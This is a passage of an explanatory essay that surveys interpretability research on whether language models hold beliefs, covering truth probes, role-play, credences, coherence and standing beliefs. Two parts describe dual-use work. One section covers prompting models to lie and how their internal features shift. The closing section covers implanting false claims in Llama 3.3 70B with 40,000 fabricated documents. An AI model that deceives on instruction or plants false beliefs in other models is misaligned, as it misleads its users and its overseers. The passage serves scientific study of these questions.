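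This is closer to what we would expect from a marker of belief, which should change when the model becomes committed to a claim and stay the same when the model is only acting. However, across individual statements, the probe's score correlated only weakly (0.21) with whether the model defended the claim. It is also unclear why Lampinen's readings reversed when these hardly moved. One difference is that Lampinen's scripts had the model discuss the topic of the test questions at length, while a description of Darwin gives it a character to play but does not argue for the aether.

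None of these experiments used plain supposition. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested its effect on models' answers, without probes. They worded a false claim in 19 ways and put it before a yes-no question. The wordings included "Suppose London is the capital of France" and "My brother believes the capital of France is London". Averaged over 16 models with up to roughly 30 billion parameters, suppositions were among the forms most likely to make a model go along with the claim, while reports of someone's belief and counterfactuals were among the least likely.

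The models seem to handle attribution correctly but not supposition. However, if somebody says "Suppose London is the capital of France. Is London the capital of France?", "yes" is a reasonable answer, because the question can be part of the supposition. A question clearly outside the supposition would be more informative, such as which city a tourist should actually fly to to see the French parliament.

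### Instructions to deceive

A liar asserts something without believing it, so a marker of belief should not change when a model follows an instruction to lie. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge statements after telling them to be honest, to be deceptive, or neither. Llama-3.1-8B's answers to simple affirmative statements matched the facts 97% of the time under the honest instruction and 10% under the deceptive one.

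Long and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Average features under the honest and neutral instructions were almost the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Under the deceptive instruction they diverged sharply, especially between layers 10 and 16 in Llama. A few features were active almost exclusively under one instruction.

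The experiment doesn't show that the model's representation of truth had flipped. Long and colleagues took activations just before the reply and trained their probes to predict the answer the model had been told to give. An honest model and a lying one are about to say different words at that point, so the activations should differ whatever the model believes. Also, the correct lie is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that can decode one can decode the other with its sign reversed. To find out whether anything like belief persists when the model is told to lie, researchers would need to train a probe on honest answers and apply it unchanged to the lies, ideally using activations from before the prompt determines which word the model must use.

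### What a character believes

Stories in which a character is mistaken let researchers test whether a model represents the character's beliefs separately from the facts. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement about what was in the pitcher. They trained two sets of probes on Mistral-7B, one to predict whether the statement was true in the story and the other to predict whether Noor would think it was true.

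Zhu and colleagues probed the model's attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. Many heads contained information about what was actually in the pitcher. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting what Noor thought, but probes on a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. They then steered the activations towards the combination "true for the character, false in fact". This raised accuracy on questions about characters with false beliefs from 33% to 66%, but lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%. Steering in a random direction left accuracy on the false-belief questions at 33%.

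So even a small model can represent a claim as someone else's belief without treating it as true, but this separation is fragile. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes follow-up work in which the representation of what is actually true was fairly stable, while the representation of characters' beliefs changed with irrelevant details of the prompt. The quality and reliability of these representations improved with model size.

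Zhu and colleagues describe the readings of what is really in the pitcher as the model's own belief. Nichols and Stich's second box should prevent this confusion. Noor and the pitcher don't exist, and a person who reads the story imagines the almond milk without believing that it exists. The probes separated "true in the story" from "true according to a character in the story", and neither is belief.

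*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) later examined how models keep track of such characters. It reports that models record which character, object and state go together, then look back to retrieve the right state. If one character can see another act, the model uses a further signal to update the belief it attributes to the observer.

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) asked whether any of this machinery is specific to belief. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue. After she leaves, the owner drives it to Juniper Lane. In a matching story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. In a third task, Python code copies a list and then changes the original. Alice's belief, the photograph and the copied list all end up out of date.

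They patched attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B and found a group in the later-middle layers that responded to this difference in all three tasks. A separate group, mostly in later layers, retrieved the answer. They steered 22 of the first group's heads to make the model answer as if Alice's belief were out of date. Steering vectors from the photograph task worked slightly better than those from the belief task, and vectors from code had about three-quarters of the effect.

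The model thus seems to handle Alice's belief largely as a stored record that may no longer match the world. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out additional mechanisms specific to belief, and they did not test whether the signal coincides with a truth direction. But their result shows how easily a researcher who had tested only the Alice stories could have called these heads a representation of belief, when they respond equally to photographs.

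Models also confuse what someone believes with what is true. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, but models were 28 percentage points more accurate when X was true than when it was false. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", models were 14 points more accurate when X was false, as we would expect if they were judging whether the doubt was justified.

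The models can distinguish the question they are asked from the question of whether X is true, but they tend to answer the second. In a sample of their written reasoning, 43% of responses mainly checked whether X was true. When X was false, these responses were right only 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. For verbs such as "believe" and "think", telling the models not to check the facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, and telling them to check lowered it to 37%. In Llama 3.1 8B, reducing attention to X while the model answered raised overall accuracy from 74% to 82% without much effect on its ability to judge whether X was true, but most of the other models gained little or nothing.

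The sentence "I believe that London is the capital of France" may be true even though the claim at the end of it is false. A probe that reads the activation at the end of the sentence could pick up the represented truth value of either one, and its score doesn't show which.

### True according to this context

The results suggest that truth probes detect whether a statement is true according to the current context, not whether the model believes it. When researchers train a probe on bare statements, the labels for truth in context and for belief are nearly the same, so nothing in the training favours belief. When the two differ, the probe's readings often follow the context. They change with the premises, reverse when the model plays a role, and, in Ying and colleagues' data, are similar for truths about Frodo and truths about water.

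Defenders of a belief reading can reply that context is often evidence. A model that hasn't seen a picture but reads that it shows four children playing in water should become more confident that the children are wet. Much of what Schouten and colleagues observed may be proper updating of this kind. But the reply doesn't explain why gibberish changed the readings, and it works badly for role-play. A model gets no new evidence about chakras from a script in which it praises them, and a sensible thinker wouldn't reverse its opinion each time the other side in a debate took its turn.

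A more promising reply is that belief and truth-in-context may lie along different directions, and that ordinary probes mix them. Suppose that each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the model believes the statement and −1 if it disbelieves it. The second is 2 if the statement is true according to the context and −2 if it is false. For bare statements the two always agree, so averaging gives the probe

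θ = (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4).

A statement that the model disbelieves but that is true in a story has the activation (−1, 2). Its score is −2 + 8 = 6, so the probe classifies it as true. The first number still records the model's disbelief perfectly, but the probe gives more weight to the second. As with negation, training on examples where the model's belief differs from what is true in the story could fix this.

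There is some evidence for separate directions. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to separate falsehoods that a character would accept from ones they would reject, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (a cosine of −0.003), although angles between probes can mislead. Their main result also counts against the deflationary account, because the aether is real according to Darwin, but playing Darwin hardly changed the readings. Lampinen's second probe points the other way, since it was trained to ignore one kind of reversal and still failed on another.

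None of these experiments looked for both directions at once. To do so, researchers could take facts that a model reliably gets right, along with falsehoods, and place them in assertions, suppositions and stories, so that what the model believes varies independently of what the text treats as true. They could then train one probe for each and test both on a kind of context absent from the probes' training data, such as role-play. If the belief probe's readings did not shift with the role-play, the deflationary account would be hard to defend.

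### Belief or acceptance

Acceptance is harder than supposition to separate from belief, because people act on what they accept. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes cannot rule out that language models only accept claims. They note that philosophers distinguish belief, which responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, from acceptance, which also depends on what is at stake. The family with the new roof would plan differently if a mistake about the price cost them nothing, but their estimate would be the same.

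Friedman and Duede think that designing data to test this with a probe would be a research task in itself. One possible experiment would use a model as an agent deciding whether to delete some files. The claim of interest is "The backup is complete." The researchers could vary the evidence by showing the model either a full log or one with a gap, and vary the stakes by making the files either unimportant drafts or a hospital's only copy of its records.

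| Evidence | Stakes | Expected reading for belief | Expected reading for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | Low | High | High |
| Full log | High | High | Lower |
| Log with a gap | Low | Low | May still be high |
| Log with a gap | High | Low | Low |

The researchers would take the reading at the end of the same sentence in all four cases. They would first need to check that the stakes affect what the model does, for instance that it deletes the drafts but verifies the hospital's backup again. If the model acts the same way whatever the stakes, the experiment can't distinguish belief from acceptance. If its behaviour changes with the stakes but the reading doesn't, the probe is probably not detecting acceptance.

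The stakes must not provide evidence about the claim. Hospitals may take more care over their backups than people do over their drafts, in which case a well-informed model should be more confident about the hospital's backup. The text could deal with this by stating that the same software made both copies. A deeper difficulty, which Friedman and Duede also raise, is that some philosophers think human beliefs are fragmented, so that a person may believe one thing in one context and something else in another. On that view, a reading that changed with the context could still be a reading of belief, and researchers would have to observe the model in many more situations to find out whether it was.

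## Degrees of belief and coherence

People hold some beliefs more firmly than others. Someone can be certain that Paris is in France but only fairly confident that the museum is open today. Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence and express it as a probability between 0 and 1. A credence isn't a belief about chances. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that someone can believe that Paris is in France with a credence of 0.99 without believing that there is a 99% chance that it is.

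Folk psychology relies on differences in how strongly people believe things. Jay might risk going to the party if he thought Sally probably wouldn't come, but not if he were nearly sure she would. If language models have states that function as beliefs, those states should vary in strength too. A truth probe's output lies between 0 and 1, so one might read it as the model's credence.

### What a probe's output measures

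A linear probe's output lies in that range only because the sigmoid function maps it there. In the earlier example, the probe w = (2, −1) gave one statement a probability of 0.92. Halving w changes that probability to 0.78, and doubling it gives 0.99. All three probes classify every statement the same way, and nothing about the model has changed. For some kinds of probe, the output is little more than a rescaled distance from the boundary between "true" and "false".

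A probe output of 0.5 is especially hard to interpret. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that the model might be unsure about the statement, or the probe might separate true statements from false ones poorly in that part of the activation space.

Researchers can calibrate a probe by adjusting its outputs until, for example, about 80% of the statements it scores at 0.8 are true. But this fits the outputs to the facts rather than to the model's confidence. Suppose a model is completely certain of 100 statements and wrong about 20 of them. A probe that detected this certainty perfectly would, after calibration, score each statement at 0.8. That score is useful for deciding whether to trust the model, but the model's credence in each statement is 1.

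### Accurate but incoherent

Another way to check whether a set of numbers could be credences is to ask whether they fit together as probabilities should:

- A statement and its negation should sum to 1.
- A conjunction should be no more probable than either of its parts.
- Two wordings of the same claim should get the same probability.

A probe can fail all three tests without making a single classification error, as in this invented example.

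| Statement | Label | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | 0.95 |
| Paris is not in France | False | 0.40 |
| Proust was a French author | True | 0.70 |
| Proust was an author from France | True | 0.55 |
| Paris is in France and Proust was a French author | True | 0.85 |

Every output is on the correct side of 0.5, so the probe's accuracy is 100%. But the first two outputs sum to 1.35, the conjunction is more probable than the claim about Proust alone, and rewording that claim lowers its probability by 0.15. A person with these credences would think it fair to pay 95 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Paris is in France, and 40 cents for one worth a dollar if it isn't. If they bought both, they would certainly lose 35 cents, because exactly one ticket pays out.

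Passing the tests is weak evidence too. The probes that learned to detect "Banana" gave nearly coherent answers about film reviews, but those answers did not depend on the reviews' content. The truth is also coherent, so a probe that assigns 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one will pass whatever the model's credences are. Coherence is therefore most informative for statements where the probe is neither certain nor always right.

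*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes training several probes together to be as coherent as possible. It suggests that if the probes come close to full coherence, we might say that the model "has beliefs" about the claims in question. However, coherence is weaker evidence of belief when the probes were trained to achieve it.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on the outputs of single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Training on varied data produced truth directions consistent across subjects. They measured coherence with calibrated probes and by testing probes across datasets, and found it was only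 moderate.

Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for single heads particularly encouraging. They conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which defines belief by its causal role. Because the coherence criterion has no threshold, a moderate result neither passes nor fails it. It is also hard to know how much of the incoherence comes from the models and how much from the probes.

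### Statements the model has no view on

A person who knows that a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. The same person will probably have no opinion about whether the city of Staakess is in Marbate. An ordinary truth probe has to place both cases on one scale from false to true.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore built a probe with three possible answers: true, false and neither. They trained it on facts about cities, medicines and word meanings, and on statements about invented things such as Staakess. It combines three linear probes that each separate one class from the other two, then converts their scores into probabilities that sum to 1. It also reads every token in the statement instead of only the last one.

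The researchers tested the method on 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified the statements about invented things as true or false, even when given the option to abstain. The three-way probe was much more accurate and transferred better to new subjects. In a steering test, the researchers changed the activation just before the end of a statement such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia" and compared the effect on the correct ending with that on a random one. The three-way probe's truth direction had almost three times the effect of the direction found by averaging (0.44 against 0.16 on a standardised scale).

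This is evidence that the model has a separate signal for statements it can't assess, but that signal may not represent suspended judgement. All the "neither" statements contained invented names, so the probe could have learned to detect unfamiliar words. A better test would use familiar words in claims that nobody can settle, such as the claim that Julius Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used the three-way probe to study how beliefs hold up alongside one another. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo would then be more fragile, although the two probabilities are the same. They define the stability of a believed statement P as

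γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x).

The variable x ranges over the other statements that the model doesn't disbelieve, and t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the probe classifies as believed. If Pr(P | x) stays above t for 88 out of 100 such statements x, the stability of P is 0.88. The estimate of Pr(P | x) comes from probing the model's activations on the sentence "Given x, P".

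In 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, typical stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. A statement's probability alone accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. The same statements tended to be unusually stable in different models, though Dies and colleagues warn that this could come from the statements or the probing method.

The probabilities were almost never exactly coherent, with at most 0.21% of the pairs of statements passing every test. But the probabilities were usually close to coherent. Making them coherent would have required a typical adjustment of 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings. These figures are root-mean-square averages over nine numbers, so an adjustment of 0.062 could mean that two of the numbers change by about 0.13 and the rest stay the same.

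Part of this coherence probably comes from how the probe was trained. The labels for "Given x, P" followed a three-valued logic in which the sentence is neither true nor false if x is false, and otherwise has the same value as P. A probe that learns these labels well will be roughly coherent whatever the model's credences are. The labels also don't depend on whether x is evidence for P, so it isn't clear that γ measures how well a model's other beliefs support P. When Dies and colleagues tried a simpler probe on the same models, the results were less coherent. They describe the probabilities as estimates rather than direct observations of a model's credences.

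They also tested whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired statements with similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and challenged its answer three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's support for its answer moved more on average when the statement was less stable. But the effects were small, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in the expected direction in only 11 cases.

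### Inferring a credence from what a model does

Frank Ramsey proposed in the 1920s that we measure people's credences by the bets they accept. Researchers can similarly estimate a model's credences from its outputs without examining its activations.

Hofweber and colleagues use the probabilities of the model's possible replies. They ask "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing (A) and all the ways of disagreeing (D), and define the model's credence as

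cr(p) = A / (A + D).

If the model gives a probability of 0.60 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.15 to "no" and its equivalents, and the remaining 0.25 to evasive replies, its credence is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that this definition measures only "revealed belief" and fails for a model that lies. It also doesn't guarantee coherence, since a model could be inclined to say "yes" to both p and its negation.

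In practice, models' answers can be badly incoherent. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B about 160 short texts, each with exactly one of three possible labels. They asked, for example, "Is it true that the label is *neutral*?" and "Is it true that the label is not *neutral*?" They first measured probabilities much as Hofweber suggests, counting only "yes" and "no". The sum of the two "yes" probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.293, and the model favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked the same model to state its probabilities as numbers, the average error fell to 0.122. The two methods also erred in opposite directions, with average sums of about 0.74 for the "yes" probabilities and 1.05 for the stated ones.

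The texts were difficult, human readers had labelled many of them differently, and the model had to answer without reasoning first. Even so, no single number seems to qualify as its credence. Li and colleagues cite another comparison in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation summed almost exactly to 1, so the problem may be much smaller in stronger models.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat each output as a noisy sign of a hidden degree of belief, z, rather than choosing one output as the true measure. They ask how well z alone explains everything the model does. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, working out which player is the werewolf in a game of bluffing, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

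For each case, they asked for 16 outputs, of which three were judgements of probability and 13 were decisions. Twelve of the decisions came in sets of three that a rational agent should treat alike. For example, they might tell the model that it should act if the probability is above one third, that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet wins two points or loses one. An agent with a credence of 0.4 should act in all three versions. Its expected gain from the bet is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points.

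Smolin and Wilder assumed that each decision depends on z in a simple way:

logit Pr(act) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)). The higher z is, the more likely the model is to act, and it is equally likely to act or not when z = σ(−α/β). They fitted α and β for each kind of decision on some of the cases. On new cases, they inferred z from some of the model's outputs and used it to predict the rest.

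This worked well for the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. The predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time and remained accurate for versions of the decision and whole settings that the researchers had left out of the fitting. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs combined. Weaker models were less predictable and often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was described as a bet. Such differences in wording had little effect on the strongest models.

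The inferred credence also depended on what the model had just written. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the probabilities they then gave came from differences in the reasoning. A probe on a bare statement may therefore miss the credence that guides a model's decision after it has reasoned.

These results are good evidence of belief for someone who agrees with Dennett, because treating the models as believers predicts what they do. But a formula that computed a risk score from a patient's age and blood tests, then compared it with a threshold, would fit the kidney-disease model perfectly. The formula couldn't play Werewolf, so success in three settings is more impressive than success in one. Still, a representationalist would want to know what inside the model corresponds to z, and Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief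 requires a particular kind of internal state.

### When the inner and outer measures disagree

Probes and outputs often agree on ordinary questions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), Qwen2-7B's own probability that an answer was true predicted correctness about as well as a probe did on three standard datasets, with scores of 0.93 to 0.95 for the model and 0.91 to 0.97 for the probe. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, output-based measures scored 0.44 to 0.64 across models, while probes scored 0.80 to 0.94.

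*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the questions on which models were most confident. On TruthfulQA, where 39% of these confident answers were wrong, two kinds of probe beat the models' confidence by medians of 0.18 and 0.30 AUROC across models. On the other datasets, the models were usually right when confident, so a probe could add little.

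*The Confidence Manifold* suggests that the models' output reflects what they believe, even when they assert the misconception, and that the probe detects whether the belief is correct.

Other disagreements don't depend on popular misconceptions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) found that probes on three models gave substantially better calibrated forecasts than the models themselves. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), activations clearly indicated when a model was working from corrupted input, but its stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final answer looked plausible. The paper attributes the gap to later layers failing to use information that earlier ones contain. If that is right, the information doesn't function as a belief about the input, at least when the model reports its confidence.

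When people's words and actions conflict, we usually judge what they believe by looking at more of their behaviour. Researchers could take a similar approach with a model by probing it on Smolin and Wilder's cases and checking whether the probe's reading predicts the model's decisions as well as z does. If it did, the two methods would support each other, and z would have a plausible internal counterpart. If the probe predicted the facts better than z but the decisions worse, it would have detected information that the model has but doesn't act on.

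*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment of roughly this kind. A model controls an agent on a grid that contains a key and a door. Probes estimate where the model takes the agent to be, whether it has the key and whether the door is open, so that the researchers can compare these estimates with what the agent does next. The model's answers to direct questions come from separate runs, so the researchers analyse them separately.

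If the two measures disagree, a follower of Dennett can go by the behaviour. A representationalist could conclude that the probe has found the wrong state, or that the model's behaviour draws on several conflicting states.

### How much incoherence belief tolerates

People's credences are incoherent too. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, most people thought a woman described as a former activist was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Psychologists have also found that the probabilities people assign to three or more competing possibilities tend to sum to more than 1, although those they assign to a claim and its negation usually sum to about 1. These findings are not usually taken to show that people have no beliefs, as they would if having beliefs required perfect coherence.

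Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that we can't give up the standard of rationality entirely, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires can explain any behaviour. We need some idea of how a rational believer would act in order to attribute beliefs at all, even though nobody fully meets that standard.

The kind of incoherence seems to matter more than the amount. If a model's probability for a claim varies between 0.75 and 0.85 as the wording changes, we can reasonably say that it is fairly confident, as we would of a person. Qwen3.8-27B's tendency to reject both a statement and its negation is more serious, because people rarely do this. If a person did it 40% of the time, we would suspect that they hadn't understood the questions. For the stronger models that Smolin and Wilder studied, the remaining inconsistency looks more like noise around a stable value, which is compatible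 with having beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether language models should be coherent at all. They distinguish a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational because they fall short of a standard that applies to them, from a toaster, which is arational because no such standard applies to it.

They argue that models trained only to predict text are arational. Belief aims at truth, so a false belief is defective just because it is false. The internal states of such a model serve instead to predict text, much of which is contradictory. Suppose that 60% of the people who answer a question in the training data agree with p, and that 55% of those who answer the opposite question agree with not-p. A model that reproduces both figures has credences of 0.60 and 0.55 on Hofweber's definition. These credences are incoherent, even though they accurately predict what people write.

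Further training can change this if it rewards truthful answers, because the model's internal states may then acquire the purpose of being true. The philosopher James Joyce argues that a system that aims at truth should be coherent. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between credences and the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Credences of 0.95 that Paris is in France and 0.40 that it is not are less accurate by this measure than the coherent pair 0.775 and 0.225, whether or not Paris is in France.

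| | Incoherent pair (0.95, 0.40) | Coherent pair (0.775, 0.225) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if Paris is in France | 0.05² + 0.40² ≈ 0.16 | 0.225² + 0.225² ≈ 0.10 |
| Brier score if it isn't | 0.95² + 0.60² ≈ 1.26 | 0.775² + 0.775² ≈ 1.20 |

The coherent pair is more accurate either way. Joyce proved that such an improvement always exists for incoherent credences, but not always for coherent ones.

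One weak point is the claim that further training makes a model aim at truth. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which is not always what is true. If a model's purpose comes from those ratings, its states may aim at approval, and what raters approve of need not be coherent.

Incoherence in today's assistants is also hard to interpret, because they learned first from contradictory text and then from rewards for truthfulness. A contradiction might be a failure of rationality or a faithful copy of the training data. To tell these apart, Hofweber and his co-authors propose training models from scratch on text whose consistency researchers control. In related experiments, they found that a model's probabilities tracked how incoherent its training data was.

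## Which state of the network is the belief that p

Suppose a model reads "Paris is in France" and a truth probe gives a high score. If the model believes that Paris is in France, at least three things in the network could be that belief. It could be the whole activation at the end of the sentence, only the activation's position along the truth direction, or the weights, which are the numbers fixed in training that turn the sentence into the activation.

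In this invented example, each activation has three numbers and the truth direction is (1, 0, 0), so only the first number affects the probe's output.

| Statement | Activation | Position along the truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (2, 5, 1) | 2 |
| France is the country that Paris is in | (2, 5, 3) | 2 |
| Dogs have fur | (2, −3, 4) | 2 |

The position is the same in every row. It records a verdict but nothing specific to Paris, so it is no more the belief that Paris is in France than the belief that dogs have fur. The whole activation does distinguish Paris from dogs, but it also carries information about wording and grammar, so it differs between the two sentences about Paris, which express the same belief. The best candidate among activations is therefore the verdict combined with whatever part of the activation encodes Paris being in France.

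The part of the network's state that is the belief that p has to encode more than the concepts in p. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". "Paris is in France" and "France is in Paris" also share their concepts, but only the first is true.

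### Standing beliefs and occurrent judgments

People still believe that Paris is in France when they are asleep. Philosophers call this a standing belief and contrast it with an occurrent judgment, which someone makes while considering a claim. Chalmers places a network's standing beliefs in its weights and its occurrent judgments in its activations. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, suggested much the same division for an earlier generation of networks.

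An activation can't be a standing belief, because it exists only while the model is processing a text. Ramsey and colleagues made this point about small networks, which have only one pattern of activation at a time. Many people, by contrast, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, along with thousands of other things. A language model keeps information about every token in the conversation so far, so it could represent many sentences as true or false at once. But it has no activation for a sentence that isn't in the conversation, and its activations don't carry over to a new conversation.

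A probe therefore can't read a standing belief directly, but it can provide evidence of one, much as a person's answer to a question does. A high reading for "Paris is in France", with nothing relevant earlier in the text, shows that the weights dispose the model to judge the sentence true when it processes the sentence. If a standing belief is simply a disposition of this kind, the probe has detected its effect.

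However, a system disposed to judge that p may not already believe it. Most people would agree at once that 4,312 is even, but it is odd to say they believed it last week. Chalmers notes that a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, which would give it infinitely many standing beliefs. A probe reading doesn't show whether the model recalled a stored fact or worked out the answer while processing the text.

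A single probe reading may also reflect the context. Where a model's verdict on a claim changes with the prompt, Chalmers suggests that the model makes different judgments at different times and has no stable belief. He compares this to what Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. Researchers looking for standing beliefs should therefore probe the same claim in many wordings and conversations, and check whether the verdict stays the same.

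### One set of weights for every proposition

The weights persist, but the same weights store everything the model has learned. Ramsey and colleagues illustrated this problem with a small network, Network A, which they trained to classify 16 propositions as true (such as "Dogs have fur") or false (such as "Fish have legs"). The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight inputs encoded the proposition's subject and eight encoded the rest, so "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. Training adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

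If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 16 × 4 + 4 = 68 weights. It also has five constants, one for each hidden or output unit, and these 73 numbers together store all 16 verdicts. For example, the codes for dogs, cats and fish all begin with 11, so the eight weights from the first two input units contribute to every verdict.

Common sense allows that Inspector Clouseau may have used his belief about the hotel, and not his belief about the train, to infer that the butler was lying. Ramsey and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition Network A used to produce an output. The network uses many weights at once to evaluate each proposition, and those weights also store the other propositions, so no single stored proposition can be singled out as the cause of the output.

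They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Network B's weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new proposition, as a new entry would in a database. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues could find nothing common to the two networks' units and weights that explained this. If human brains worked in the same way, people who believe that dogs have fur might have nothing psychologically important in common, and folk psychology's laws about them would have no basis.

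One reply identifies each belief with the network's disposition to produce a certain activation when it receives the proposition. Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions last, but object that they are not discrete. The dispositions for "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fur" depend on many of the same weights, so it is hard to say that one was causally active while the other was not. The network also has dispositions for propositions it was not trained on. It correctly answered "true" to "Cats have legs", for example, and it is unclear whether it believed this before anyone asked.

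Egan argues that a state can have a separate causal role even if it is spread over many parts of the network. Geneticists say, for instance, that a certain gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, even though the complicated chemical structure that makes up the gene probably has no special importance in biochemistry. Egan also mentions a simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread across the network.

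Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden discrete code would seriously undermine their argument. They compared it to a computer's memory, where the parts of a sentence may be scattered over many addresses, yet someone who knows the system can erase that sentence alone. But they wanted evidence that networks probably have such a code, and one small example doesn't provide it for networks in general. Egan's gene example shows that a scattered state can be a cause. To answer the question about Clouseau, though, we also need a way to tell which of two overlapping states was the cause.

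The requirement may be too strict. Egan notes that someone who forgets having unplugged the phone also stops believing that they have unplugged something. So nobody loses exactly one belief, and we can require at most that a network be able to lose a small cluster of related beliefs.

### The discreteness of verdicts

Language models differ from Network A in a way that helps folk psychology. Network A processed one proposition at a time, whereas a language model can process several statements in a row. Patching experiments suggest that information about each statement's truth is concentrated at particular tokens and layers.

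Suppose a model reads the butler's alibi, then that the village hotel is closed, that the morning train no longer runs, and that the butler is lying. Its judgments about the hotel and the train are in different activations, so an experimenter can change one without changing the other. If changing the hotel judgment alters the judgment about the butler, but changing the train judgment does not, we have good reason to say that the model relied on the hotel. Schouten and colleagues did something close to this when they pushed premises towards falsity and measured the effect on a hypothesis. The question about Clouseau therefore makes sense for judgments about statements in the text, and researchers can try to answer it.

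Standing beliefs don't gain the same discreteness. If the text never mentions the train, there is no sentence about it to probe, and any information the model has about the train is in weights that also store everything else it has learned. The truth direction doesn't single out a belief about the train either, because it is supposed to be the same for every statement.

The case for discrete beliefs would be stronger if a model called up particular facts on its own. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes research that traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku turned inputs into outputs, and found that it answers some questions by combining separate facts. If one fact appears as a step in reaching an answer and another relevant fact does not, the model resembles Alice, who wanted two things and went to her office because of only one of them. This makes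 discrete standing beliefs more plausible than they were for Network A, but it shows only that the facts are discrete when the model uses them, and their storage could still overlap.

### Falsehoods trained into a model

Researchers can more easily test whether probes can detect standing beliefs when they have implanted the beliefs themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV league in 2022. Others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

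They compared three methods. The first was a persuasive prompt that stated the falsehood and left the weights unchanged. The second, model editing, made targeted changes to the weights that link a subject to a fact about it. The third was to train the model on 40,000 documents that took the falsehood for granted, including made-up news articles and textbook passages, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

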